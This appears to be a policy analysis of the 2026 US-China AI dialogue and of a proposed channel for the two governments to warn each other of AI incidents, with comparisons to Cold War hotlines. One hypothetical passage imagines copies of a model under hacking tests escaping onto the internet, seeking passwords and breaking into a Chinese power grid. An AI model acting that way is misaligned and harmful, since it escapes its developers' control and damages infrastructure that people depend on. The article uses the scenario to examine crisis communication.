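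Arranging the first session took four months. In July, sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

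According to ThePrint, a source told Reuters that the Americans were also worried about a future Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, and that they wanted to raise the alleged "distillation" of American models at the meeting. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The American complaint is mainly about copying, and Chinese state television had asked Washington to keep complaints about competition separate from real security threats.

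The session took place in New York around 20 September. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations, at the offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The Americans proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

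China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase the commerce ministry also used for the tariff talks. Neither government said whether the two sides had agreed on any of Triolo's basic terms.

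### One dialogue with two names

Xi's state visit to Washington began a few days later, on 23 September. Xi urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, noted on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). A few sentences on AI followed in two press statements.

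The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts match almost word for word, as the accounts of the nuclear sentence did in 2024. Both set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

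The White House calls the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese officials did not use it in their own statement.

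The difference could matter because a lawyer could read "SI incidents" as covering very few systems, given the usual meaning of superintelligence, and "AI incidents" as covering nearly all of them. Bessent uses the American term for models that companies are testing now, which suggests that the two governments mean roughly the same thing. They would be wise to put that in writing before either has to decide whether to send a warning.

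The two texts also give slightly different dates for the next exchange. The White House said "by November 2026", and China said "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it the next round, so Beijing apparently counted the New York session as the first.

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the chance of accidental escalation. She argues that they aren't arms control, because they don't restrain anyone's AI and include no enforcement or verification. They should be judged as confidence-building measures, so an incident channel can succeed even if the race continues, but it fails if nobody uses it in an emergency.

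At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which said the Chinese statement gave few details. Neither government has said which of the two channels would handle an accident involving a military AI system.

### What did Bessent promise before Shenzhen?

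Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed that each would have a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents.

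Sullivan could have said most of this. Bessent wanted to show that two nations can reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", which amounts to managed competition, and he warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, science and culture, but the remarks reported in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) did not mention AI. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list model testing or human authority over decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The American side expected to discuss both subjects, but there was no public sign that Beijing had accepted them.

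### Did China confirm the Shenzhen understanding?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him.

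China does not appear to have confirmed it. Xinhua issued the official Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), that afternoon, and China's internet regulator republished it. The account quotes Xi as saying the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. It contains nothing about military decisions. Xi's single sentence on AI comes after drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud.

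The Chinese account also uses the American term "super intelligence" only in its summary of Trump's remarks, which lists it with farm products and energy as areas where he wanted more cooperation. For Xi's remarks, it uses the normal Chinese term for AI.

China's readout didn't mention military AI, but that is weak evidence that nothing was agreed. China's first account of the Lima meeting also left it out, and a fuller version followed. No fuller version seems to have followed this time. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

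There are two likely explanations. Xi may have privately accepted a specific point about military operations, which would be a new commitment, and preferred not to announce it. Or he may have repeated his general position on human control, and Bessent may have told CNBC what he took it to mean.

Trump also told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention such rules either, only that the two sides will write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump had warned at the Shenzhen meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may distinguish between global rules,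 which he rejects, and a deal between two presidents. Until somebody publishes a draft, his remark shows only that he is willing to describe the talks as a success.

### How Shenzhen compares with Lima

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Major military actions", according to Bessent |
| What people must do | "Maintain human control" over the decision | Be "involved" |
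| Published form | Same words in both governments' readouts | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes | None found for military decisions |
| Definitions or checks | None | None |

If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the nuclear promise. An accidental war between the United States and China would probably begin with conventional weapons near Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and the nuclear promise would not apply until much later.

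The standard is weaker, though, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. People were involved in the strike on the school in Minab, and someone who reads a recommendation for ten seconds before pressing a button also counts as involved.

Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways in one interview. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version would ban the automatic guns and missiles that both countries' warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles when a crew could not react in time, so he can hardly have meant that. The last version would let AI choose every target, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

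The useful meaning is somewhere between the two, and the governments would have to work it out. They could begin by defining "major", perhaps as any strike on another state's forces or territory, and then say what the person must know and be able to stop. The armed forces would also have to turn the answer into orders, which a Treasury secretary can't do.

The change in form is the larger step backwards. Both governments published the 2024 sentence, so either could later hold the other to it. If a Chinese drone sank a ship without human approval in 2027, an American diplomat could quote only an American official, not a text that Beijing had published.

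### Did the promised November exchange take place?

As of early December, neither government seemed to have reported a separate session of the dialogue in November. EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that the two governments had announced no date for the dialogue apart from the Shenzhen summit. A week earlier, Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Phoenix TV reported that he planned to consult the Chinese side on "super intelligence" while there.

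The governments may therefore regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. That would fit the wording of the September texts, but the presidents can't settle what counts as an incident or compare methods for testing models in a few minutes of a meeting. Officials may also have met privately without announcing it.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in mid-December, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. Their main remaining business is trade. Reuters expected them to deal with unfinished tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and with the tariff truce, which they had extended by only two months in September. The published plans include no specific decision on AI. The summit would be a convenient place to publish rules for the incident channel, or at least a date for the next session.

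### How would an incident channel work?

The channel has to answer four questions, and the two governments have so far said very little about any of them:

| Question | What they have said | What they have not published |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A serious incident involving a country's own models, according to Bessent | How serious it must be, and whether near misses or military systems count |
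| Who sends it? | Either government | Which office, and how it would learn of an accident at a company |
| Who answers? | The other government | Which office, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, share evidence or delay retaliation |

The trigger is the hardest to define. Under the Helsinki agreement of 1975, Cold War governments were supposed to give three weeks' notice of military exercises in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops, and anyone could tell whether an exercise was that large. An AI incident has no equivalent of a troop count. METR has documented dozens of cases in which AI systems misbehaved at the big companies, and if Washington sent Beijing an urgent message about each one, the people receiving them would soon stop reading carefully.

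One workable rule would be to send an urgent warning whenever a developer's system enters computers in the other country without permission. An engineer can usually tell that this has happened without judging how dangerous it is. Other incidents could go into a routine report every month or so.

China might want a wider definition of a serious incident. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI risk as a matter of the Communist Party's security as well as international security. A Chinese official could argue that an American chatbot helping people organise protests counts as a serious incident, and Washington would refuse to report it. A rule about unauthorised access would avoid this dispute.

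Bessent spoke of each country giving warning about its own models. That description also leaves a gap for freely available models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the model's developer and the Chinese government may both be unaware of the attack.

### Following one accident through the channel

Suppose an American company is testing a new model on hacking exercises late on a Saturday night in California. A faulty connection lets several hundred copies of it onto the internet, where they look for passwords that might help them with the test. Some get into the network of an electricity company in southern China, where it is Sunday afternoon.

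The electricity company's security staff see an intruder coming from American IP addresses and moving faster than any human team could. Since 2023, Western officials have accused Chinese hackers of preparing to sabotage American infrastructure in a crisis, so Chinese officials would naturally suspect the Americans of now doing the same to them. Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing centre behind the main unofficial talks, has warned that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

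Six hours later the American company's engineers notice what has happened and shut the agents down. Only the company now knows it was an accident, and no federal law requires it to notify anyone. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but it generally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those reports go to a state agency, which has no line to Beijing.

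If the company does call Washington, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious. Delay is dangerous, because Chinese security services will be deciding how to respond to an attack that they believe a government ordered. But the official might reasonably want to wait until Monday, since the power is still on in China. The company's lawyers are also reluctant to admit to breaking into a foreign power grid.

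A good warning would say that the intrusion was accidental and list the addresses the agents used, the time they stopped and the machines they had reached. The Chinese side could check much of this in its own records. If the traffic did stop at the stated minute, the message would be more believable. But the records can't prove that the intrusion was accidental, because a spy agency that had just been caught could send the same message.

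An honest message is therefore more useful if earlier ones have turned out to be true. The two governments have good reason to report some accidents that do little harm, because doing so could build such a record.

The message also has to reach the right people in Beijing. If it goes to He Lifeng's trade staff, they would have to pass it on a Sunday to whoever protects the power grid and whoever is considering retaliation. The Chinese side would then probably ask for the agents' full records, and the American company would object because those records could reveal how its model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited, nonsensitive technical information, and the addresses and times in this example would qualify.

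Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes summarised. He wrote that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### What older hotlines can teach

The best-known precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The two governments signed an agreement to set up the link the following June. The link carried typed messages instead of voices, which gave each side time to translate and think. Pentagon staff monitored it day and night, and operators at both ends exchanged test messages every hour.

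The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet leaders where the aircraft were going and why, so that they would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would similarly have to let one side explain an alarming movement before the other draws its own conclusion.

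A hotline only carries messages, and Washington and Moscow later added rules about when to send one. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make it harmless. The agreement is only a couple of pages long. The published texts on AI contain no rules about what triggers a warning or what the sender must do next.

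The United States and China have a less encouraging history of communicating in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, a senior adviser on Asia to President Biden, complained that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

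Chinese officials justify this by saying that American ships and planes cause the danger by operating so close to China, and that a reliable hotline would only encourage the Americans to take more risks. Chinese officers also have little authority to speak before the leadership has settled on a position. Beijing has sometimes closed channels to show anger. It suspended several kinds of military talks after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023.

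The closest precedent to an AI channel dates from 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed to hold regular ministerial talks about cybercrime and set up a hotline for stalled requests. The talks lapsed after 2017, under Trump's first administration, as relations worsened.

The incident channel has some advantages over the military ones. Officials may find an AI accident easier to admit because it embarrasses a company before it embarrasses an army. Trade officials also have a better record of talking to each other than military officials do. He Lifeng complained about new American trade curbs in a video call with Bessent in July 2026, according to a Global Times headline. But if Beijing thought that Washington had attacked its power grid, people who had never spoken to Bessent's staff would soon be deciding how to respond.

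The subtitle of the article by Kelly and colleagues suggests that the two capitals acquire "a habit of talking" before a crisis. Their institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient communications system that would prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. The hourly tests of the old hotline created a similar habit of talking and assured operators that the equipment worked and that somebody was at the other end.

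Rehearsals would also help. A Tsinghua researcher quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, including communication about incidents and joint or parallel exercises for imagined AI emergencies. The two governments could spend an afternoon rehearsing their response to the accident described above. They would learn who answers the phone, without having to reveal anything about their models.

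### Were the talks direct, senior and sustained?

Sullivan wanted direct contact between the two governments, and the 2026 talks clearly provided it. For more than two years, only academics and former officials had met regularly to discuss AI risk. In 2026, serving officials negotiated with each other and agreed on a text.

The officials who led the talks were also much more senior than those in 2024. According to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024), a special assistant to the president and an acting special envoy from the State Department led the American team in Geneva. A foreign ministry department led the Chinese team. In 2026, the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier led the talks, and both could speak directly to their presidents.

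Bessent and He are senior enough to create an incident channel, but they lack the expertise to decide what should go through it without engineers and intelligence officers. In 2024 China's delegation included officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. It is unclear from public accounts of the New York session whether either side brought similar officials.

Linking the AI dialogue to trade lets the two governments discuss AI at the frequent meetings their trade negotiators already hold, without creating a new bureaucracy. But it also makes the dialogue depend on the tariff truce. If the truce collapses in Miami or soon afterwards, the trade consultations may stop, and the AI dialogue could stop with them.

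It is much too early to call the talks sustained. By early December the two governments had publicly confirmed only one working session on AI, the same number as in 2024. Three presidential meetings in about six months kept AI on the agenda, but presidents don't have time to write notification rules. The new talks could also lapse, as the Geneva talks did. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* says that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration.

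Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful after the Washington summit. He told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The effort would be more credible if the two governments named the officials responsible and scheduled several sessions in advance. Career staff would also need to run the channel, so that it didn't depend on Bessent keeping his job.

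### Did Sullivan's essay have any influence?

No official appears to have credited Sullivan's essay with restarting the talks. The officials who explained the change of policy in May attributed it to alarm over Mythos. The model appeared a few months after the essay and presented both governments with a specific danger, whereas Sullivan had listed several.

In February, Sullivan said that Trump and Xi should agree to put their teams to work on AI risk, and in May they did. But Chinese scholars had also called for official talks beforehand, and the public evidence doesn't show whose advice, if anyone's, the presidents were following.
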